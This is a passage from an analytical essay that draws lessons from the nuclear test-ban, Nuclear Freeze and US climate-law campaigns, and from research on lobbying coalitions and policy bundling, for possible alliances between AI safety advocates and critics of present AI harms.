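The losses came later, when the protests faded even though the arms race continued. Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that the number of nuclear tests rose after 1963, and Burr and Montford write that underground testing became routine. The world had about 33,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 70,000 in 1986. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* argues that pressure to stop testing declined because fallout was no longer a major public concern. Higuchi adds that moving the tests underground hid the damage the continuing arms race was doing to health and the environment.

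This is the weakness of Sunstein's kind of agreement when circumstances change. People who had joined to protect their children's milk no longer had a reason to march, and opponents of the arms race could no longer use the danger to milk to make their case.

The treaty was only partly to blame for the quiet that followed. The historian Paul Boyer also pointed to the Vietnam War, which drew the peace movement's attention away, and to a general feeling that the superpowers had the danger under control. The treaty also stopped the two largest sources of fallout, though France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. According to Burr and Montford, a 2001 government study tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Meyer thinks people should judge such campaigns by what changed, not by whether the marchers got everything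 they demanded. By that standard the test-ban campaign succeeded, but it also made the next campaign harder.

### The Freeze and its one demand

The next mass movement against nuclear weapons began with a narrowed proposal. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, suggested that American peace groups unite behind two goals: a freeze on nuclear weapons and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she also urged the groups to stop asking for an American halt alone and ask instead for a joint halt with the Soviet Union, which she thought most Americans would support.

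The Nuclear Freeze campaign proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was short enough to fit on a placard, and people could endorse it without becoming pacifists. The campaign set up its headquarters in St. Louis instead of on the East Coast, to look less like the usual peace movement. Hundreds of national organisations endorsed the Freeze, including the Catholic Church, the American Nurses Association and the AFL-CIO, although unions had mostly supported the Cold War. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, and that autumn voters approved the Freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% support.

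Even this campaign took on a second cause at the New York rally, whose theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". That gave people who cared more about poverty a reason to take part. But the petitions and ballot measures covered only the Freeze, so the wider theme did not change what voters were approving.

*Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) recounts how the nuclear freeze resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 as members of Congress added conditions. The House passed it in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but it was not binding, and one supporter told his colleagues, "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution." The Senate rejected a similar one. Even when a movement agrees on a clear demand, legislators who want credit for supporting the demand can still weaken it.

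#### Ranchers, Mormons and the MX missile

Cortright, who led the peace group SANE at the time, describes a second coalition that more closely resembles an alliance with opponents of data centres. The government wanted to build 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, and move them around a base covering 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities, environmentalists, taxpayers' groups and the Mormon Church joined the peace movement in opposing the plan. The Church also condemned the arms race.

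The regional alliance stopped the planned base in Utah and Nevada, but the missile programme continued. The peace groups then took the fight to Congress and, with the lobbying organisation Common Cause, got the number of missiles cut to 50 by 1985. SANE, one of the peace groups, could continue after the land dispute ended because it had its own lobbyists, and members in many congressional districts. A peace group that had existed only as part of the regional alliance might have ended with it.

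#### How much the Freeze achieved

Historians disagree about the results. Henry Maar argues that President Reagan's re-election in 1984 did the campaign "irreparable damage", because his opponent, Walter Mondale, had endorsed the Freeze. Cortright replies that activists went on to win votes against weapons programmes and nuclear tests, and that Reagan had adopted much of their language during the election. Wittner goes further and says the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, because the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and begun to reduce their arsenals.

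Wittner's claim depends heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and said that antiwar movements had influenced his thinking. But the failing Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race, and Reagan had his own reasons for disliking nuclear weapons. Meyer takes a middle position, counting Reagan's change of tone as a small gain that led to larger ones but noting that military spending rose and NATO deployed its new missiles anyway.

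*Coalitions and Political Movements* (Rochon and Meyer, 1997) collects research from several disciplines on the Nuclear Freeze campaign as a coalition. Meyer later argued that such campaigns are hard to sustain because a simple demand can unite people who want different things only while the government seems to be ignoring them. A broad coalition can therefore start to decline with its first success, when officials return to negotiations. Moderate supporters then conclude that the experts are dealing with the problem, and the rest can no longer agree on what to ask for.

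### Two attempts at a climate law

American environmental groups have tried two kinds of alliance. In 2007 several of the largest groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, joined the heads of more than two dozen large companies in the US Climate Action Partnership. They spent two years negotiating a plan for cap and trade, in which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The environmentalists expected their business partners to bring Republican votes.

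In June 2009 the House passed a bill along these lines by 219 votes to 212. Conservative protesters filled legislators' local meetings that summer, and Republican senators who had once supported similar laws withdrew their support. In July 2010 the Democratic leader in the Senate gave up because he could not get the necessary 60 votes.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the failure of the cap-and-trade campaign on its strategy. She compared it with the campaign for health reform, which passed in March 2010 under the same president and Congress and in the same weak economy. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations, had spent $47 million, largely on organising outside Washington. Its members agreed on detailed principles in advance and kept up the pressure on Democrats in their home districts.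 They did not get the public insurance plan they wanted, but they still supported the final bill.

The climate partnership had nothing similar. It spent millions on advertising, but when opponents organised in the states, few voters there were ready to defend a complicated bargain between companies and environmentalists. Skocpol accepted working with business and thought unlikely allies could be very effective, but she argued that corporate leaders no longer controlled the Republican Party and so could not deliver its votes. She suggested returning the money from carbon permits to the public in equal payments. One such proposal would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year, giving ordinary people a reason to support the law.

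Skocpol's diagnosis drew several rebuttals. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2013) listed one titled "The Problem Wasn't the Green Groups". Skocpol herself accepted that the Senate's 60-vote rule and the Democrats from coal and oil states made failure unsurprising. Health reform was also an easier test of outside organising. It had been a Democratic priority for decades and offered insurance to more than 30 million people, while cap and trade would have raised energy prices. With only one success and one failure, we cannot separate the effect of the coalition from the effect of what each bill offered.

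#### The Inflation Reduction Act

In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law that offered benefits to many more groups. It contained about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits. Developers of wind and solar farms got a much larger credit if they paid standard construction wages and trained apprentices, and a bonus for using American materials. Buyers of electric cars got a credit only if the car was assembled in North America. The law also set a minimum tax on large corporations and let the government negotiate some drug prices.

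The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed without a single Republican vote. The Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but they had just 50 senators, so any one of them could demand changes. Joe Manchin of West Virginia insisted that the government continue to offer land and sea for oil and gas drilling. Climate groups got subsidies instead of a general limit on carbon emissions. The final law also left out an earlier version's money for childcare and paid family leave, so some of the people who had campaigned for the wider package helped to pass a law without their part of it.

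Supporters hoped the factories would protect the law, since most of the new investment went to Republican-held districts. Political scientists call this a feedback loop, in which a law gives people an interest in defending it. Skocpol's classic example is Social Security, the public pension system, which recipients have voted to protect for decades.

The defence only partly worked. In August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the energy credits, but the following July nearly all of those still in the House voted for a law that ended many of the credits. Credits for electric cars stopped in September 2025, and those for rooftop solar panels at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, developers of wind and solar farms had to start building by July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and geothermal energy survived into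 the 2030s, as did support for carbon capture and many kinds of factory. The power to negotiate drug prices also remained.

Joining climate policy to jobs helped pass the 2022 climate law and gave parts of it some protection, but it did not turn Republican legislators into defenders of climate policy. The parts that survived were mostly ones that Republicans or established industries already liked. Survey experiments have tested whether such packages attract voters, but not whether they attract senators or survive a change of government.

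### How far these cases apply to AI

AI campaigners already use several of these examples. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds hope in how quickly British abolitionists changed public opinion on a practice deeply embedded in the economy. Public opinion did change within a few years, but the law against the slave trade took twenty, and slavery itself lasted three decades more. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years cannot adopt a plan that leaves the main danger for a second campaign.

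The committee of 1787 could also accept a partial victory because, although it left terrible suffering in place, abolitionists were free to organise again. Safety advocates may not get that chance, so a partial victory over AI is acceptable on the same terms only if the part left out cannot cause a catastrophe in the meantime. The old two-step method works much better for present-harm critics, who can win protection for actors one year and for warehouse workers the next, although the delay harms the warehouse workers.

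The Freeze is a closer match in speed, since a million people marched little more than two years after Forsberg's groups published their proposal. Its demand also resembled a pause in AI development, and its campaigners had the same answer to the objection that rivals would race ahead. But satellites and seismographs could help each superpower check the other's missiles and tests, and campaigners did not have to explain what a nuclear explosion was. A ban on superintelligence needs agreement on what counts as superintelligence before anyone has built it.

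#### Visible harm and invisible progress

The test-ban campaign should worry safety advocates most. Fallout was a visible sign of the arms race until governments found ways to test without producing it. Similarly, if AI companies made chatbots safe for children, compensated artists and paid for their own electricity, much of the public anger would fade while the companies trained more powerful models out of public view. Leicht describes almost the same outcome in warning about models that companies use only internally.

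The parallel has limits. AI progress is easier to hide than nuclear testing was, because scientists could detect most large underground explosions from far away, while outsiders have no equally good way to observe what a company is training. But many present harms would be much harder to separate from advanced AI than fallout was from the bomb. A more capable system may also replace more workers, so people who fear for their jobs would still have a reason to oppose it.

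Data centres are more like the MX missile's base than like contaminated milk, because they are large, they need land and water, and residents can stop one without stopping the technology. SANE's experience suggests that a safety group can gain from such an alliance if it still has its own staff and its own demand when the local fight ends. PauseAI UK still had its own staff and demand at the end of 2026, after its joint march with Pull the Plug.

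#### Inherited enemies and missing rewards

The brewers' example fits AI less closely, because they opposed women's suffrage only for its link with temperance, whereas the large AI companies already oppose many demands from both camps. A union that supported a safety bill would not make a new opponent of OpenAI. Safety advocates who backed a data-centre moratorium, however, could turn the building-trades unions against them, since those unions have no other quarrel with them. The split of 1840 is also relevant mainly to a merger. Present-harm critics and safety advocates have never shared a society, a treasurer or a business committee, so neither side can leave with the other's money.

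The climate partnership resembles an alliance between safety groups and a friendly AI company. Such a company can offer expertise and access, but Skocpol's account is a reason to ask whether it can deliver the votes it promises. The Inflation Reduction Act's approach is harder to copy. The act paid companies to build things, and some of those companies defended their subsidies in 2025. A halt to AI development would produce no factories or tax credits, so its supporters would need another way to win loyalty. They could perhaps offer the public a share of AI profits, though that carries the same risk to a halt as Sanders's proposed AI wealth fund.

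Climate campaigners had a common aim despite their quarrels. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab told Transformer that their many groups work together because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. She was unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a similar aim. A Hollywood writer and a researcher who fears superintelligence both want limits on AI, but they lack a shared measure of progress like the one global temperature gives climate campaigners.

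#### The campaigns nobody remembers

People choose famous campaigns as historical examples, and campaigns usually become famous by winning or coming close. This makes every method look more effective than it was. Many groups must have made one clear demand, recruited respectable partners and achieved nothing. Failures are easy to forget, and even the Quaker petition of 1783 would be more obscure if the committee of 1787 had not succeeded.

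Forgotten groups can also contribute more than their fame suggests. Forsberg dropped her second demand in a 1979 speech to Mobilization for Survival, a coalition that campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear power and for spending on human needs. Few people outside the peace movement remember the coalition now, but it had brought together in one room the people who started a campaign that drew a million marchers, more than its own wide programme ever attracted.

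## What studies of coalitions have measured

Historians studying a single campaign, such as the Nuclear Freeze or the campaign against the slave trade, have to judge which of its allies, opponents and timing mattered, because nobody can rerun it with different demands or partners. Researchers can learn more by comparing many coalitions, including forgotten ones that failed, or by running experiments that randomly assign people to read about different proposals.

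Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, recounts that early statistical studies found that lobbying in a coalition was either unrelated to success or associated with less of it. Later studies found that coalitions' success varied with who belonged to them and what they were lobbying about.

### Who the partners are

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain, and measured whether each got the policy it wanted. Coalitions that combined different interests, such as businesses and campaign groups, did better than uniform ones on issues where many lobbyists were active, but worse where few were. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so they value a sign of broad support. When few lobbyists are active, diverse partners still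 have to settle their differences but gain less from showing broad support.

Preemption of state AI laws attracts lobbyists of every kind, so a mixed coalition would probably have an advantage there. The definition of a reportable safety incident may interest only a few specialists, so an expert group might do better without partners on that issue. In summarizing the study, Junk calls the differences statistically significant but does not give their size, which a union would want to know before joining with a difficult ally.

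The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied whether committees in the US Congress take up a bill, an early obstacle to its passage. The study, which Lorenz describes in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, covered more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014. Committees were substantially more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions did no better than small ones, and in Lorenz's summary they did somewhat worse. The supporters' campaign contributions made almost no difference.

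A coalition's diversity helped most when no single party held all three of the House, the Senate and the presidency. That will be the case again in January 2027, when the Democrats, who won both houses in the November 2026 midterms, take control of Congress under President Trump. But getting through a committee is only a first step, and the bills Lorenz studied were not a random sample. Lorenz also counted groups as a coalition if they had publicly taken the same side, whether or not they had worked together, so the result supports separate campaigns for the same bill as much as it supports an alliance.

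Laws often leave the details to government agencies, which publish a draft rule, invite comments and issue a final version. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that groups co-signed on nearly 350 US rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. She used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a comment shared with the final rule, and took more shared text as a sign of more influence. Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had more influence than coalitions of one kind. Coalitions of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage.

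In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), an interview about a draft of the study, Dwidar called the size of the effect "striking" but gave no figure. She said she had checked whether comments and final rules matched only because both quoted the draft rule, by removing such quotations from about 225 comments. The new scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. A harder problem is that an agency may have planned a change before it read the comment asking for it. Shared text is also a poor measure of importance, since one short clause can matter more than a page of definitions.

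Her finding about party gives reason to doubt that the pairing of Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon will impress officials. The finding may not apply to Congress, where members have to face voters and a Republican senator may need to see Republican allies.

Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. This can be true alongside Junk's seemingly opposite result, because Dwidar's finding is about coalitions in general, while Junk compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones.

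A second study by Dwidar, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, examined how organisations representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor lobbied for members who face more than one disadvantage. Joining a coalition did not by itself predict influence, but having diverse partners and money did. A small institute that studies algorithmic bias might therefore gain little from an alliance with other small institutes.

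### Partners who join likely winners

The groups in these studies chose which coalitions to join, and groups may prefer a campaign that already looks likely to win. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its mixed membership as a sign that it will succeed.

Groups prefer to back bills that are likely to pass, which can make a broad coalition look useful even when it has no effect. Suppose legislators consider 100 bills. Fifty are popular and pass 60% of the time, and fifty are unpopular and pass 10% of the time, whoever supports them. Broad coalitions back 40 of the popular bills but only 10 of the unpopular ones. Bills with broad coalitions would then pass 50% of the time, and the others 20%.

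| | Popular bills | Unpopular bills | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad coalition | 40 | 10 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Narrow coalition | 10 | 40 | 10 of 50 (20%) |

In this example, broad coalitions win two and a half times as often but have no effect on whether bills pass. Researchers can compare bills on the same topic or with similar sponsors, but they cannot observe everything lobbyists know about a bill's chances. Conversely, if sponsors recruit every ally they can find when a bill is in trouble, broad coalitions will lose often and look less useful than they are.

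Lobbying studies can also fail to measure dilution. If a safety group drops its demand for outside audits to join a coalition, and the coalition then wins, the researcher records a success. In the rule for when joining is worth the loss, such studies help estimate the coalition's chance of winning, *c*, but not the share of a member's goal that survives, *s*.

Dodyk raises a different doubt about whether policymakers should trust a coalition more than its members. In Dodyk's mathematical model, two groups can test whether a proposal is good and choose which results to show a policymaker. If they lobby separately for rival proposals, competition pushes them to reveal what they find. If they unite behind one proposal, they can show a good result and hide a bad one, and the policymaker cannot tell whether a second test went badly or never took place.

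One of Dodyk's illustrations starts with a 25% chance that the proposal is good. A favourable test raises this to 60%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 10%. These figures imply that one result of each kind would leave the chance at 33%. A policymaker who sees only the favourable result, and allows for the possibility of a hidden one, should estimate about 51%. If the policymaker accepts anything above 45%, the coalition can win approval for a proposal that the policymaker would have rejected after seeing both results.

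In the model, this happens only when the partners' aims differ moderately and the policymaker has no strong alternative. When the alternative is strong, the groups need two good results to succeed, so they pool their evidence and the policymaker is better informed. A union and a safety group that jointly tested a chatbot could address the suspicion by announcing their tests in advance and publishing every result.

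### Adding other causes to a climate bill

Experiments avoid self-selection by randomly assigning the proposal each person sees. The experiments closest to the AI question come from climate policy, where campaigners disagree about whether laws on carbon emissions should also cover jobs, housing and health care.

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, surveyed 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. They used a conjoint experiment, in which each person repeatedly chooses between two policy packages with randomly selected contents. Researchers can then estimate how much an item helps or hurts support by comparing how often people choose packages with and without it.

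| Change to the climate package | Effect on the chance that people choose it (percentage points) | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Lower |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Lower |
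| Retraining for fossil-fuel workers | +6 | No clear change |
| Household energy bills up $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 | Lower |
| Household energy bills up $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 | Lower |

Health insurance and free tuition raised support most among Black and Hispanic respondents, and the minimum wage raised it most among Black respondents. People on low incomes responded more strongly than others to most of the social policies. But the most popular addition, a job guarantee, raised support only enough to offset the effect of a further $25 a month on household bills. Among the climate measures, a ban on petrol cars lowered support in both parties, while closing coal plants by 2030 gained about as much support among Democrats as it lost among Republicans.

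The main weakness is that people had to choose one of the two packages, even if they disliked both. A gain of 12 points means that people chose a package over its rival more often, not that it won over 12% of the public. Participants also did not hear from opponents, who in a real campaign would attack the least popular item.

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, asked a simpler question and got a less hopeful answer. In 2021 they divided 2,521 American adults into five groups. One group rated four climate policies on their own, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The others rated the same policies combined with something else. None of the additions raised support:

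- **Social justice**, such as a commission to monitor how policies affect women and racial minorities, lowered support by 0.05. Conservatives liked the package less, and liberals did not like it more.
- **A pause on new environmental regulations**, meant to attract conservatives, lowered support by 0.08. Liberals withdrew some of their support, and conservatives did not replace it.
- **Economic redistribution**, such as higher taxes on the rich or help for unions, made no measurable difference.
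- **Better roads, bridges and railways** made no measurable difference either.

A fall of 0.05 is the same as about 15% of people moving one step down the four-step scale. The margin of error for the two additions without a measurable effect was about 0.04 either way, so they may still have caused a small gain or loss.

The studies differ partly because choosing between two packages is a different task from rating one. Bergquist and colleagues also told people what each package would cost and which party sponsored it, while Marshall and colleagues left both out. Bergquist's sample had about three Democrats for every two Republicans, and Marshall's had equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, so an addition that pleases Democrats and leaves Republicans unmoved will seem more popular in Bergquist's study.

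For AI campaigners, the environmental pause is the most worrying result because it resembles preemption, a concession meant to attract the other side. If people reacted the same way, a safety bill that overrode state laws would lose supporters on the left without gaining any on the right. Economic additions look safer than social-justice ones, at least with conservatives. But voters in the two parties started closer together on AI than on climate, so the reactions could be milder. Neither experiment involved legislators, whose votes follow party more closely, as they did on the Inflation Reduction Act.

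### Radical tactics and radical demands

Moderate groups also have to decide whether a radical flank helps or harms them. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In the first, participants read about a group with either a moderate aim (better conditions on farms) or a radical one (an end to all use of animals for food). The group either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics, in which activists blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and some advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

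Radical tactics by one group slightly increased support for the more moderate group, by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points, and willingness to act for it rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Participants saw the moderates as less extreme by comparison and identified with them more. A radical aim without radical tactics did not reliably increase support for the moderates.

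In the animal-rights experiment, combining a far-reaching demand with peaceful protest did little to help other groups. PauseAI also combines the two, so the result casts doubt on the common hope that demanding a complete halt to AI development will make compulsory testing look reasonable.

The experiments met Leicht's condition that the public can tell the groups apart, because each group had its own name and description and participants did not read about shared donors or members. The results are therefore consistent with his view, but the experiments did not test the case he feared, in which the public cannot tell the groups apart. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents may deliberately link moderates to radicals, which could cancel the benefit or reverse it. They add that people are more likely to contrast two groups when they read about them within minutes of each other than they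 would be in ordinary life.

Extreme tactics also harm the cause as a whole. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump. Blocking traffic, damaging property and similar tactics reduced support because people identified less with the movement. A moderate group with its own name might still gain from comparison with a radical one, but in a merged organisation the moderates and radicals would share a name.

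### Testing a combined message about AI

None of these experiments shows whether a safety group should mention extinction and job loss in the same leaflet. Hoes and Gilardi gave their participants separate sets of headlines, and the Social Change Lab's 2026 experiment ranked AI harms against each other. To find out, a researcher would need to compare appeals about extinction, appeals about present harms, and appeals that combine them. A combined appeal might reach people worried about either extinction or present harms, but it might also make a familiar complaint about jobs sound far-fetched.

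A good test would vary who signs the message as well as what it says, because a letter from a teachers' union may persuade people who would ignore the same letter from a safety group. Detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would take about 800 people in each group, or 3,200 for the three appeals and a comparison group that reads nothing.

The Social Change Lab has argued for combining the two causes. Its Waging Nonviolence article, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, lists five things that movements need: a shared grievance, an event that provokes people, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. The Lab thought anger about AI was too scattered, and wanted campaigners to connect the Hollywood writers' strike and wrongful arrests with insiders' warnings about existential risk.

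Such a list is hard to test, because anyone can explain a failed movement by naming something it lacked. Later events support parts of it. Sign-ups to PauseAI UK surged in September 2026 after alarming news, much as one would expect from the article. But residents won their data-centre votes without connecting their complaints to extinction.

### How much partners need to agree

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviewed research on how coalitions form, last and succeed, and identified five factors behind their formation. One is social ties, which the meeting in New Orleans created among people who had mostly never met. But people who campaign together also get to know each other, so a link between ties and alliances does not prove that introductions produce alliances.

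A report from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) uses earlier research to distinguish loose coalitions from close ones. Groups in a loose coalition may not need to share many beliefs, but groups that often work together may need to. The report also cites research in which coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology. Safety advocates and present-harm critics might therefore bargain harder with each other than with groups that share their views.

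*Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, by Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, reviewed 80 articles on professional lobbying published between 1985 and 2023. It found that shared ideology and the prominence of an issue were among the main influences on whether groups joined forces. The evidence was mixed on whether weak groups are especially likely to do so. Most of the articles covered the United States or the European Union, so they provide little evidence about a coalition that would have to work in China as well.

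The lobbying results apply best to single-purpose alliances. The groups Dwidar studied signed one comment on one rule, and the coalitions Junk studied worked on particular issues. The climate experiments are closer to a shared platform, although they tested several demands in one law and did not measure whether the groups behind those demands could work together.

None of these studies compared separate groups with the same groups after a merger. The evidence on beliefs suggests that a merger would strain relations between partners who disagree about superintelligence, and there is little reason in the lobbying studies to accept that strain. Officials in those studies responded to support from different kinds of organisation, but a union and a safety group would count as a single organisation if they merged.
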